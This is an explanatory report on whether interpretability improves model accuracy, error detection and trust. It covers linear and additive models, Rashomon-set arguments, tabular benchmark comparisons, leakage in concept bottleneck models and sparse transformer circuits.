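# Does interpretability make AI models more accurate, their errors easier to find, and their use more trustworthy?

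## What does it mean for a model to be interpretable, and what is that supposed to improve?

A machine-learning model is a rule for turning inputs into predictions, which a computer fits to past examples. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, and hospitals use them to estimate a patient's risk. Interpretability is, loosely, how well a person can understand what a model does and why. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define it as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human", and they trace the demand for it to goals that nobody can fully specify. A developer can measure accuracy on examples held back from the fitting. But no one can list every situation in which a self-driving car has to be safe, or every kind of unfairness a lender ought to avoid, so people want to examine the model's reasoning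 and judge it for themselves. Doshi-Velez and Kim see no need for interpretability in tasks like sorting mail by postal code.

A small case makes the idea easier to see. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, built a formula for apartment prices on the Upper West Side of New York:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

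The formula prices a 750-square-foot apartment with one bathroom at $840,000, which a reader can calculate by hand. The reader can also see that an extra bathroom adds $350,000 whether the apartment is a studio or a family home, and that the number of bedrooms has no effect. A reader can therefore work out where the formula will go wrong before seeing a bad prediction. For example, it prices a one-bedroom, 726-square-foot apartment with three bathrooms at $1,516,000, which is $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom.

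Now suppose that a large neural network, a model made of millions of adjustable numbers called weights, gives exactly the same price as the formula for every possible apartment. Its owner can enter an apartment with one bathroom, then with two, and see that the price rises by $350,000. After a few dozen tries, the owner might guess the whole formula. But there may be no single weight that represents the price of a bathroom, and the owner can't tell by reading the weights whether the pattern holds for untested apartments. The formula and the network are equally accurate and differ only in what a person can learn by reading them.

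The formula doesn't show whether bathrooms cause high prices or just tend to come with expensive apartments. Lipton (2016) warns in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that weights that look intuitive can be fragile. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or weak immunity. Similarly, the $350,000 per bathroom comes from a model whose only other input is floor space, and it might well change if bedrooms were added.

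### Four things called interpretability

The apartment formula is an interpretable model, meaning one whose workings a person can follow. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe such models as obeying constraints that make them easier to understand and that differ by field. Examples include a scoring rule short enough for a doctor to memorise and a small decision tree (a chart of yes-or-no questions). A larger example is an explainable boosting machine, or EBM, which adds up one learned curve per input, plus a few curves for pairs of inputs. The opposite is a black box, which Rudin and colleagues define as a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. By that definition, the apartment formula would be a black box if a company sold its price estimates and hid its coefficients.

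Lipton divides this sort of transparency into three properties. A model has simulatability if a person can work through the entire calculation in reasonable time, decomposability if each part has its own meaning, and algorithmic transparency if the fitting procedure is understood well enough to prove, for example, that it reaches a unique solution. The apartment formula has all three. It would lose simulatability if it had a thousand inputs, and decomposability if square footage were replaced with an engineered index that nobody could put into words. This is why Lipton denies that linear models and decision trees are inherently interpretable; a deep enough tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A decade later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models under the same three headings, while calling interpretability an ill-defined concept.

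A post-hoc explanation leaves the black box as it is and adds an account of its output afterwards. In the most common form, according to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the account is a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of what the black box does. Four methods come up constantly:

- LIME tries the black box on many slight variations of one case and fits a small linear formula to the results, which approximates the model near that case only.
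- SHAP starts from the model's average output and divides the gap between that and the output for one case among the inputs. If the average apartment had 1.5 bathrooms and 1,000 square feet, the average price would be $1,265,000, and SHAP would account for the $840,000 apartment with −$175,000 for bathrooms and −$250,000 for floor space.
- A saliency map highlights the parts of an image where a small change would most affect the output.
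- A counterfactual explanation gives a change in the input that would have changed the result: with a second bathroom, the apartment would have come out above $1 million.

These accounts are limited because they mostly cover one output at a time. If a network adds $350,000 for a second bathroom and nothing for a third, LIME could give a bathroom price of about $350,000 for a one-bathroom apartment. That price is correct for that apartment but badly wrong for one with three bathrooms. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) argues that most available methods are, at best, "locally reliable but globally misleading".

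Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also write out their reasoning in ordinary sentences. One of them might price the apartment and add a paragraph about its single bathroom and modest size. The paragraph reads rather like the formula, but unlike the formula, which is the computation itself, it is more output, and the computation behind the price may or may not have followed the steps in it. Lipton raised this problem in 2016 about an older design, in which researchers trained a second model to put a game-playing system's strategy into words by imitating explanations from human players. Those words might look plausible without describing the system's decisions. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computed, and plausibility is the degree to which it convinces a person.

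*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), counts work as mechanistic interpretability only if it examines a model's internal parts and establishes cause and effect by intervening on them. In the apartment network, a researcher might look for a group of units whose activity rises with the number of bathrooms, then hold that activity fixed and check whether the price still changes with the number of bathrooms. SHAP can show that bathrooms matter to the price, but not the steps by which the network gets from one to the other.

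*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) uses "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably and notes that no consensus exists on exact definitions. In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Broniatowski (2021) distinguishes an explanation, which describes how an output came about, from an interpretation, which gives its meaning for someone's purposes. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation is that the car's computer detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should go to a mechanic. The distinction is useful, but much of the literature doesn't observe it. In this report, "interpretable" describes models that a person can follow, and "post-hoc explanation" refers to an account that a separate method adds after training, without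 assuming what either is good for.

### Seeming clear and being usable

Any of these can leave a person feeling that they understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim complain that researchers largely evaluate interpretability by a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". Someone declares a class of models interpretable, such as short rule lists, and then looks for the best model within that class. Such work establishes apparent interpretability, which means that a model seems understandable, whether or not this helps anyone do anything. Functional interpretability is understanding that shows in how well people perform a task.

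Not everyone defines interpretability mainly by performance. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) treats it as mainly a feature of a model's form, which one could assess without asking any user. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) treats it as a matter of degree that depends on the particular user. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues go further and argue that user behaviour should define it, "not what appeals to the modeler's intuition". Their position is more useful for finding out whether interpretability improves anything, because a model can meet a definition based on form without helping its users.

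Other work on interpretability uses "functional" differently. Doshi-Velez and Kim call an evaluation "functionally-grounded" when it involves no human subjects, which is almost the opposite of the meaning here. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) uses "functional interpretability" to refer to whether a person can follow the function that a model uses to reach its answer.

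We can test a model's functional interpretability by asking whether a person can predict its outputs, tell the right ones from the wrong ones, and change the model as intended.

Simulatability can be measured by testing how well people predict the model. In experiments with apartment prices, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues take the absolute difference between the model's price and a participant's guess of it. Barez and colleagues propose comparing people who have an explanation with people who don't, and counting only the difference. Without that comparison, a good score might just mean that the model is easy to guess. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a reverse task, in which a person sees an input and an output and must work out what change would produce a different output. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues similarly that accounts of a network's internals should specify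 what will happen under changed conditions, so that the results can prove them wrong.

Error detection is noticing that a particular output, or a pattern in the model, is wrong. It is easy to confuse with diagnosis, which is finding the cause of a known error. In one of the tasks that Barez and colleagues recommend, people receive outputs that contain errors and try to identify the cause. That suits a developer with a bug report, but a loan officer sees outputs that aren't labeled as right or wrong, and has to notice an error before looking for its cause.

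Editing a model is easier than getting the intended result, because an edit that fixes one prediction can make others worse. Someone who thinks the formula's price for the three-bathroom apartment is too high can easily cut the bathroom figure from $350,000 to $200,000. But the data that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used include a three-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment of 1,530 square feet that sold for $2.53 million. The formula's price for it is already too low, at $1.97 million, and the edit would lower it to $1.67 million. A better repair would keep the bathroom figure and add a penalty for having more bathrooms than bedrooms.

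Passing one test doesn't guarantee passing another. A person can calculate exactly the model's price of $1,516,000 for the one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms without asking whether anyone would pay it. A local estate agent might see that the price is unrealistic without knowing how the model calculated it.

### What interpretability is supposed to improve

Advocates tend to promise several benefits at once. Rudin and colleagues write that interpretable models are easier to troubleshoot, that interpretability "often begets accuracy", and that it is a key element of trust. The argument connecting these claims is that a developer who can see the bathroom figure may notice that bedrooms are missing, fix the formula, and end up with a more accurate model. This is reasonable, but it applies to someone who can refit the model, and the loan officer can only accept or reject its output.

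It helps to separate the claims made for interpretability. One is that it makes the model more accurate. Another is that it improves team accuracy, which is how often the final decision is right when a person decides with the model's help. Team accuracy can fall below the model's own if people overrule correct outputs, and it can exceed it if they have information the model lacks. A third claim is that interpretability makes errors easier to find.

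The last claim is that interpretability gives people a better basis for trust, but Lipton asks what "trust" means. If it means confidence that a model performs well, a sufficiently accurate model justifies it and interpretability adds nothing. If it means feeling at ease, it may serve no purpose. Trust is more useful when it depends on which cases the model gets right, because a person then knows when to keep watching. Rudin and colleagues write that interpretable models "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself", and the decision may be to distrust. Laws that require explanations tend to rely on several of these claims together.

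Trust also differs from use. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and point out that people may have to rely on a system they distrust. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, under-reliance means rejecting a right one, and appropriate reliance means accepting the right outputs and rejecting the wrong ones.

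Interpretability can improve one of accuracy, error detection and trustworthy use without improving the others, as an invented example shows. A model judges 100 loan applicants, yes or no, and gets 80 right. A loan officer makes the final decision, so rejecting an output corrects it if it was wrong and introduces an error if it was right.

| | No explanation | With explanation | Accepting everything |
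|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 60 | 74 | 80 |
| Right outputs rejected: under-reliance | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 20): errors caught | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong outputs accepted: overreliance | 8 | 15 | 20 |
| Right final decisions: team accuracy | 72 | 79 | 80 |

With the explanation, team accuracy rises from 72 to 79, but the share of errors caught drops from 60% to 25%. Accuracy rises because the officer agrees with the model more often and the model is usually right. An officer who accepted every model decision without looking at the applications would reach 80 and catch no errors. If an experiment reported only team accuracy, the bottom row, the explanation would look like a success. Yet final accuracy is the most common objective measure in the literature that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, used in 16 of 22 studies.

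Even the full table leaves out what the officer thought before seeing the model's output. Someone who had already reached the right answer and then agreed with a correct output hasn't shown any ability to judge the model. Most of the studies in the review therefore ask people for their own answer first, then show them the model's, then let them revise.

Whether the explanation in the table helped depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. With the explanation, the officer rejects 14 fewer correct outputs but accepts 7 more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong output is exactly twice as bad as rejecting a correct one, the explanation makes no difference overall. If it is more than twice as bad, the officer was better off without the explanation, despite making more mistakes.

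## Are interpretable models less accurate on data in tables?

Banks, hospitals and courts keep much of their data in tables, with a row for each person and a column for each fact about that person. Many researchers believe that complicated models make the best predictions from such data, and that choosing an interpretable model therefore means giving up some accuracy. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it "a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability".

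A single counterexample would show that the trade-off isn't necessary, but Rudin also claims more broadly that complex classifiers often do no better than much simpler ones after preprocessing, when the data are structured and the features (the input columns) are naturally meaningful. This claim fits tables much better than images, because features like age and the number of missed payments are meaningful, while a single pixel of a photograph isn't.

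One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, but a list of three if-then rules that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts re-arrest equally well. Rudin reports that standard machine-learning methods have no clear advantage over interpretable ones on this problem either, which suggests that the result isn't just due to COMPAS being a mediocre black box.

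A second example comes from a 2018 competition run by FICO, the American credit-scoring company. The organisers asked for post-hoc explanations of black boxes that predict loan defaults, because they thought no interpretable model would be accurate enough. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods on FICO's 23 features. It measured AUC, the chance that a model gives a random defaulter a higher risk than a random non-defaulter (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Boosted trees scored 0.789, an eight-layer neural network 0.792, ordinary logistic regression 0.801, and an interpretable additive model 0.806. The scores varied by two or three hundredths between test sets, so this order is weak evidence of which method is best. A decision tree with only seven endpoints got about 72% of cases right, the same as the boosted trees.

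### Why there might be a simple model to find

Rudin's group has also tried to explain such results mathematically. They start from an observation by Leo Breiman, the statistician who invented random forests (models that average many decision trees). Breiman noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes.

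Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, make the idea precise. Take a class of models F, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. Write L(f) for the average loss of a model f on the training data (its error rate, for example), and f* for the model in F with the lowest loss. For a margin θ, the Rashomon set is:

{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

If the best tree gets 20% of cases wrong and θ is 0.01, the set contains every tree that gets at most 21% wrong. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole class that belongs to the set. If 500 of 10,000 trees qualify, the ratio is 5%.

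A large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. Each model can be represented as a point in space, with models that make similar predictions close together. Suppose every complex model has a simple one within some distance δ. Then any ball of radius δ that fits inside the Rashomon set contains a simple model, because there is one within δ of the ball's centre. Since that simple model is in the set, it is nearly as accurate as the best complex one. If four such balls fit without overlapping, the set contains at least four simple models. Similarly, if every point in a city is within 100 metres of a fire hydrant, any neighbourhood with room for a circle of that radius contains a hydrant.

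A long, thin neighbourhood could have the same area and no hydrant, so a high Rashomon ratio makes a simple model likely but doesn't guarantee one. The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that simple models lie close to all the complex ones. Rudin and colleagues think this is reasonable, since shallow decision trees can approximate deeper ones. But suppose a patient is at risk when exactly one of two biomarkers is high, and safe when both are high or both are low. A model that adds up a separate score for each biomarker can't come close to that pattern, however many good complex models there are.

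Even when a simple model exists, it can be hard to find. The search for the best sparse tree or scoring rule can be NP-hard, so the computation may become impractical on larger problems. Semenova, Rudin and Parr therefore suggest running several standard methods first. If they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set (the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one) may be large, and it makes sense to look for an interpretable model in it.

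### What noise has to do with it

Why would so many models be about equally good? Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, point to randomness in the outcomes. Whether someone commits a crime within two years of leaving prison depends partly on things that no table records, such as whether they will find a job. Their argument has four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable. Take a model that is wrong on 10% of cases and flip each outcome with a probability of 20%. The model is now wrong on 26% of cases (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20). The variance of its error on a single case, which is p(1 − p), rises from 0.09 to 0.19.
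2. More variance makes the training data a worse guide to new cases. The authors prove a bound on the gap between the two, and its main term grows with the square root of the variance. In this example, it would grow by almost half if nothing else changed.
3. An analyst who tests models on held-back data sees that the complex ones do worse than they promised, and switches to a simpler class. When the authors added noise to real datasets and chose the depth of decision trees by this kind of test, they ended up with shallower trees.
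4. The simpler class has a higher Rashomon ratio, because a move to more complex models adds bad ones much faster than good ones. The authors found this on 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under some assumptions.

So the statement that noise raises the Rashomon ratio needs some care. Much of the rise comes from the analyst's choice in step 3, which shrinks the class until good models make up a larger share of it. Semenova and colleagues also have a result that doesn't rely on this choice: with noisier outcomes, the models in the set tend to disagree more in their predictions, which suggests that there are more of them. (That disagreement might also interest a rejected loan applicant, whom an equally accurate model could have accepted.)

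Step 3 looks like the weak point because it relies on a simpler class of models being the only remedy for a model that does badly on new cases. An analyst can instead average many complex models, or start from a model that has already learned from other datasets.

Noise also explains why it is harder to copy a black box than to match its accuracy. Suppose a black box and a simple model judge the same 100 loan applicants, and each gets 75 right. Both are right on 65 applicants and both are wrong on 15. Each is right on 10 that the other gets wrong. The simple model predicts defaults as accurately as the black box, but it is only 80% accurate as a copy, because the two agree on only 80 applicants. To become a better copy, it would have to reproduce the black box's mistakes as well as its correct predictions.

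The difference is that a black box normally gives the same output every time for the same input. A copy's errors therefore can't be due to chance, and every simplification that changes an output makes the copy less accurate. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* argues that if a simple explanation matched the black box perfectly, the explanation could replace it. Simplicity can therefore reduce accuracy in copying a black box without reducing it in predicting who will default.

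Breiman argued in 2001 that accurate prediction generally requires complex models, a problem he called the Occam dilemma. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that this conflicts with his other observation, that many models can be about equally good, because some of those models should be simple. Her argument requires enough noise in the data and a class of simple models that approximates the complex class well. Rudin accepts that huge neural networks dominate in vision and language, where the right answer rarely depends on chance, as when identifying a chair in a photograph.

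Part of the disagreement is about the word "simple". According to Rudin, Breiman probably meant linear models and the trees that his 1984 algorithm, CART, produced. Rudin considers both too crude. A linear model has to raise or lower a person's predicted risk by the same amount for every year of age, whereas the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off. CART builds a tree one split at a time and never checks whether a different tree of the same size would have been better. Rudin's own simple models fit on an index card or a sheet of paper, and they include optimised trees and models that add up curves.

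### How an additive model makes a prediction

Among models that add up curves, the explainable boosting machine (EBM) appears most often in comparisons with black boxes. Its formula is:

g(prediction) = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here b is a baseline, each fᵢ is a curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ is a grid of corrections for one of the selected pairs. When the model predicts a quantity such as a price, g leaves the prediction unchanged.

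Take the one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which the linear formula priced at $1,516,000. An EBM for the same market might work like this, with invented numbers:

| Term | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Baseline | $1,200,000 |
| Curve for bathrooms, at 3 | +$550,000 |
| Curve for floor space, at 726 square feet | −$280,000 |
| Curve for bedrooms, at 1 | −$60,000 |
| Pair term, at 3 bathrooms and 1 bedroom | −$480,000 |
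| Predicted price | $930,000 |

The bathroom curve can flatten, so a third bathroom can add less than a second. The pair term adjusts the price for the unusual combination of three bathrooms and one bedroom, which separate curves can't single out. Without the pair term, the price would be $1,410,000. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will default, the sum is the logarithm of the odds. A sum of −0.6 gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^0.6), or about 35%.

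Each curve is independent of the others, so a developer can inspect one and even redraw it by hand. But an EBM with 30 inputs has at least 30 curves, and few people could work through all of them in their heads. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* classes EBMs as decomposable, and only decision trees and compact formulas as simulatable.

EBMs are closely related to boosted trees, one of the most popular kinds of black box. Programs such as LightGBM and XGBoost produce boosted trees by adding up many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Any of those trees can combine several inputs. An EBM also uses boosting, but it builds its curves one input at a time and then adds the pairs of inputs that most reduce the remaining error. Comparing the two therefore gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a model loses by leaving out interactions among three or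 more inputs.

### What the benchmarks show

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, the largest recent comparison of interpretable models, tested nine methods for predicting quantities on 137 real datasets and seven methods for predicting yes-or-no outcomes on another 79. It included no black boxes, so it can't settle whether interpretable models are less accurate. For quantities, EBMs and symbolic regression (a search for a formula that fits the data) were consistently the best. For yes-or-no outcomes, the ranking changed from dataset to dataset. Methods that explicitly look for sparse models took much longer to train, which the authors call an "interpretability tax". These results help someone choose among interpretable models, and they suggest that the EBM fairly represents such models, at least for quantities.

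The same paper describes an earlier comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, who focused on additive models and found strong evidence against the supposed trade-off. But their study used a narrower selection of datasets and left out other kinds of interpretable model.

*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) does include black boxes in its comparison. It introduces IAIML, a method that limits the number of patterns and terms a person would have to check. Across 40 datasets, IAIML's average AUC was within 0.014 of that of tuned boosted trees, and it used roughly 14 to 28 times fewer components. EBMs had slightly higher AUCs than IAIML but needed much larger lookup tables.

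Only 24 of those datasets are real. Krishnamoorthy designed the other 16, which are synthetic, to test whether a method can find interactions between inputs. They can't show how often such interactions occur in hospital or bank records, and the average over all 40 depends partly on how many tests of each kind the author included. IAIML beat every other method on datasets where pairs of inputs mattered and single inputs revealed little. It did worse where the outcome depended on three or more inputs together, as we would expect from the argument about hydrants, because no model limited to pairs can closely match a three-way pattern.

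Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *TabArena*. They kept 51 of the 1,053 datasets they reviewed from earlier research, rejecting duplicates, data that didn't come from a real prediction task, and tables with fewer than 500 or more than 250,000 training rows. They tried up to 200 random settings for each method, and the settings for EBMs came from the developers of EBMs. The leaderboard has stayed open to new methods.

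TabArena ranks methods by Elo, the rating system from chess. It compares each pair of methods on every dataset, and the one with the lower error wins. A random forest with default settings has a fixed rating of 1,000. If one method is d points ahead of another, its expected win rate is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of the time.

*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the ratings of 99 methods as of the end of October 2026, and the table below shows a few of them. The win rates against EBM follow from the ratings. The last column shows the average gap between each method's error and that of the best method on the same dataset.

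| Method | Elo | Expected win rate against EBM | Best method's error is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained network) | 1,957 | 98% | 4.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees), tuned and ensembled | 1,411 | 71% | 17.1% |
| EBM, tuned and ensembled | 1,254 | – | 20.6% |
| Random forest, default settings | 1,000 | 19% | 28.0% |
| Linear model, tuned and ensembled | 988 | 18% | 33.8% |

So tuned boosted trees should beat an EBM on about seven datasets out of ten. But Elo ratings reflect how often a method wins, not by how much, so a method that was always slightly better would have a very high rating. Judging by the last column, LightGBM's error is only about 4% lower than the EBM's. (This is approximate, because averages of ratios don't divide exactly.) If an EBM had an AUC of 0.900, a 4% reduction in the remaining error would raise it to 0.904. Many users would give up that improvement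 for a model they can read.

The gap is wider when models predict quantities than when they predict categories. LightGBM's expected win rate against EBM is 66% on TabArena's 38 classification datasets and 89% on its 13 regression datasets, although the uncertainty for regression is large. Switching to a different interpretable model wouldn't obviously close the gap, since EBMs were among the best interpretable models for regression in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. The linear model's poor rating supports Rudin's complaint about Breiman, since treating linear models as representative of all interpretable models makes the trade-off look much bigger than it is with an EBM.

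Tuning effort also matters. With default settings, EBM is rated 1,192, slightly above LightGBM at 1,184 and slightly below XGBoost at 1,209. Someone who runs one of these programs without tuning it might therefore lose no accuracy by choosing EBM, the interpretable one. However, TabArena's ratings may slightly overstate how well a single EBM performs. By default, TabArena averages several copies of a model, each fitted to a different part of the data, and its "ensembled" entries also combine different settings. The result is harder to read than a single EBM, which a bank could print out for an auditor.

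### Pretrained models and the "myth"

Pretrained tabular models have replaced boosted trees as the strongest competitors to interpretable models. A pretrained tabular model is a neural network that its developers have trained on a huge number of tables, often synthetic ones. A user gives it the training table and a new row, and it outputs a prediction without any further fitting. These models are black boxes by any reasonable definition, because there is no fitted formula to inspect and each prediction depends on both the network's weights and the rows that the user supplied.

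Pretrained models now dominate TabArena. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a technical report on one such model, notes that the top ten consisted entirely of pretrained models and AutoML systems, which automatically tune and combine many models. In Cheng and colleagues' ratings, which leave out AutoML systems, the top ten are all pretrained models.

They are also improving fast. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* reproduces the leaderboard from 10 June 2026, when TabPFN-3 was the best single model, with a rating of 1,673. By the end of October it was in twelfth place. Over those months, the gap between EBM and the best single model grew from 401 points to 703, while the gap between EBM and LightGBM hardly changed, going from 161 to 156. Kumo-Tabular's error is roughly 17% lower than the EBM's, which would turn an AUC of 0.900 into about 0.917. That is four times the reduction boosted trees achieve.

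Pretrained models may have more trouble outside TabArena's small and medium-sized tables. In June, *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced *BeyondArena*, a benchmark of 142 datasets, some with more than 100,000 rows and some with grouped rows, such as several visits by one patient. The paper found that tuned conventional methods beat the open pretrained models on large or grouped data. By the end of October, newer pretrained models led the benchmark's overall ratings for both classification and regression, but those ratings don't show whether these models had caught up on large or grouped data. The ratings don't include an EBM.

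Rudin's claim that interpretable models are not necessarily less accurate still holds, since the FICO data are an example of a real problem where they lose nothing against the black boxes that Rudin's group tried. The broader claim now looks weaker. In 2025, Rudin wrote that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent on a multitude of noisy problems" and that they can't. A year later, such networks were clearly ahead on a collection of real tables that researchers had chosen carefully and without trying to favour neural networks.

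One defense of the broader claim is that TabArena's average may hide what happens on noisy data. If the outcome is mostly chance, no model can do much better than a good simple one, so the pretrained models' lead should come mainly from datasets with little noise. This is quite plausible, and someone could check it by sorting the 51 datasets by how predictable their outcomes are. The published ratings sort them by type of task instead. If the lead turned out to be just as large on the noisy datasets, the explanation would probably lie in step 3 of the argument about noise. What a pretrained network learned from other tables may protect it from overfitting without any move to a simpler class of models.

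The other defence is that the data in real projects isn't fixed. Erickson and colleagues tested methods on the data as they found it, and acknowledge that better features could change the ranking. From 2007, Rudin's team tried to predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes from dispatchers' notes and electrical records that went back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. But power engineers could understand the logistic regression, and their comments helped the team correct the data and redefine the problem, which made the predictions more accurate.

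That is a good reason to build an interpretable model early in a project. It is a weaker reason to use one at the end, because the team could have fitted a black box to the corrected data and kept whichever model did better. A lender in the same position can compare the accuracy of an EBM and a pretrained model on its own past applicants. If the two are as close as the models on the FICO data, the lender gives up no accuracy by choosing the EBM. If the pretrained model is clearly better, the lender has to decide whether being able to read the EBM is worth the extra mistakes.

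## Does making a neural network interpretable reduce its accuracy?

Rudin's case for simple models applies to data whose inputs mean something on their own, unlike the pixels of a photograph. Words mean more than pixels, but the effect of "bad" in a review depends on whether "not" comes before it, so scoring each word separately is also of limited use. For images and text, the question is therefore whether anyone can build a neural network that people can understand, and how much accuracy it would lose.

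### Concepts between the image and the answer

The best-known design for images is the concept bottleneck model, which dates from 2020. It makes a prediction in three steps:

1. A network turns the photograph into a list of internal numbers, as any image network does.
2. From those numbers, it computes a score between 0 and 1 for each of a set of named concepts, such as "curved beak" or "red wing".
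3. A second model, often just a weighted sum, predicts the species from the concept scores alone.

Training these models requires photographs labeled with the concepts as well as the species. A birdwatcher who sees that the beak is straight can then change the "curved beak" score from 0.9 to 0 and get a new prediction. In the original experiments, on knee X-rays and birds, the models were about as accurate as ordinary networks, and correcting their concept scores made them considerably more accurate.

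Concept bottleneck models therefore seem to lose almost no accuracy by being interpretable. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) tested whether that accuracy comes from the concepts. CUB, the standard benchmark for these models, has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and researchers normally use 112 of its concepts. A concept bottleneck model identified 73% of the test birds, and a popular variant, the concept embedding model, identified 77%. Saralajew and colleagues then trained classifiers on the human annotations for each image, without the photographs. The best one identified 37.5%.

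The 37.5% isn't a strict limit. A single online worker labelled each photograph, sometimes wrongly. The worker also had to tick yes or no for whether a beak was curved, while a network may detect that it is slightly curved. But labelling mistakes and these finer distinctions seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Much of the gap is probably due to leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) defines leakage as the concept layer passing on information about the answer that the concept labels don't contain. Suppose a network gives "curved beak" a score of 0.91 for one species of gull and 0.95 for another. A person would read both as "yes", but the model that predicts the species from these scores can learn to use the difference to tell the gulls apart. Concept embedding models can leak more directly, because they pass along extra internal numbers with each concept. When Saralajew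 and colleagues predicted the species from a concept embedding model's visible concept scores alone, accuracy fell from 77% to 70%.

Rounding every score to yes or no made almost no difference to the ordinary concept bottleneck model, because the usual training labels give every photograph of a species the same concepts, whether or not they are visible. A network can therefore recognise the species first and fill in the concepts afterwards, as a birdwatcher who has recognised a robin can report a red breast without looking at it. The models matched these labels about 95% of the time, but the labels agree with what annotators saw in the individual photographs only 82% of the time, so the models must have been predicting features that weren't in the picture.

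To test how much this matters, Saralajew and colleagues built models that had to compute each concept score from one small patch of the photograph. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, accuracy in predicting species from the scores fell from 72% to 43%. Even then, the scores for body features peaked near the body only 18% of the time, because the head was a better clue to the species.

This also undermines the birdwatcher's correction. If the "curved beak" score mostly reflects the species, the second model has learned to use it as evidence of the species, so changing the score to match the beak may not have the intended effect. In the concept embedding model, blurring the relevant body part lowered the average concept score by only 0.034 but changed the predicted species in 19% of cases.

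Some leakage may be harmless. A list of 112 concepts omits many features that distinguish one bird from another, and a model that also uses those features will make fewer mistakes. Saralajew and colleagues object only to crediting the extra accuracy to the concepts before anyone has checked where it came from.

Newer work tests for leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that they carry no information, and retrains the model. Any accuracy above chance must then come from leakage. A second test replaces a model's concept scores with the true values, which should raise its accuracy. This sharply lowered the accuracy of one earlier design, whereas the paper's own model showed no sign of leakage in either test. But a low leakage score doesn't show that a model uses its concepts to predict the answer. In *Measuring What Matters*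 (2026), one design scored almost zero because it predicts the answer from the image without using its concepts.

The other main design for images, the prototype network, stores parts of training images and classifies a new image by how closely its parts resemble the stored ones. It can therefore highlight a beak and show a similar beak from a known species. Nobody has to label concepts. However, Saralajew and colleagues point out that a location inside a deep network needn't correspond to the same location in the image. An apparent match between beaks may therefore depend on the whole bird.

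### Removing most of the connections

Even a concept model without leakage shows only which concepts it found, not how the network found them. A more ambitious approach is to make the computation itself readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried this with small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In an ordinary, or "dense", transformer, each neuron has so many connections that it tends to take part in many unrelated computations. The team trained models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

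They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a quotation with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could still do the task while everything else was held at its average activity. They required a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later in the network, an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

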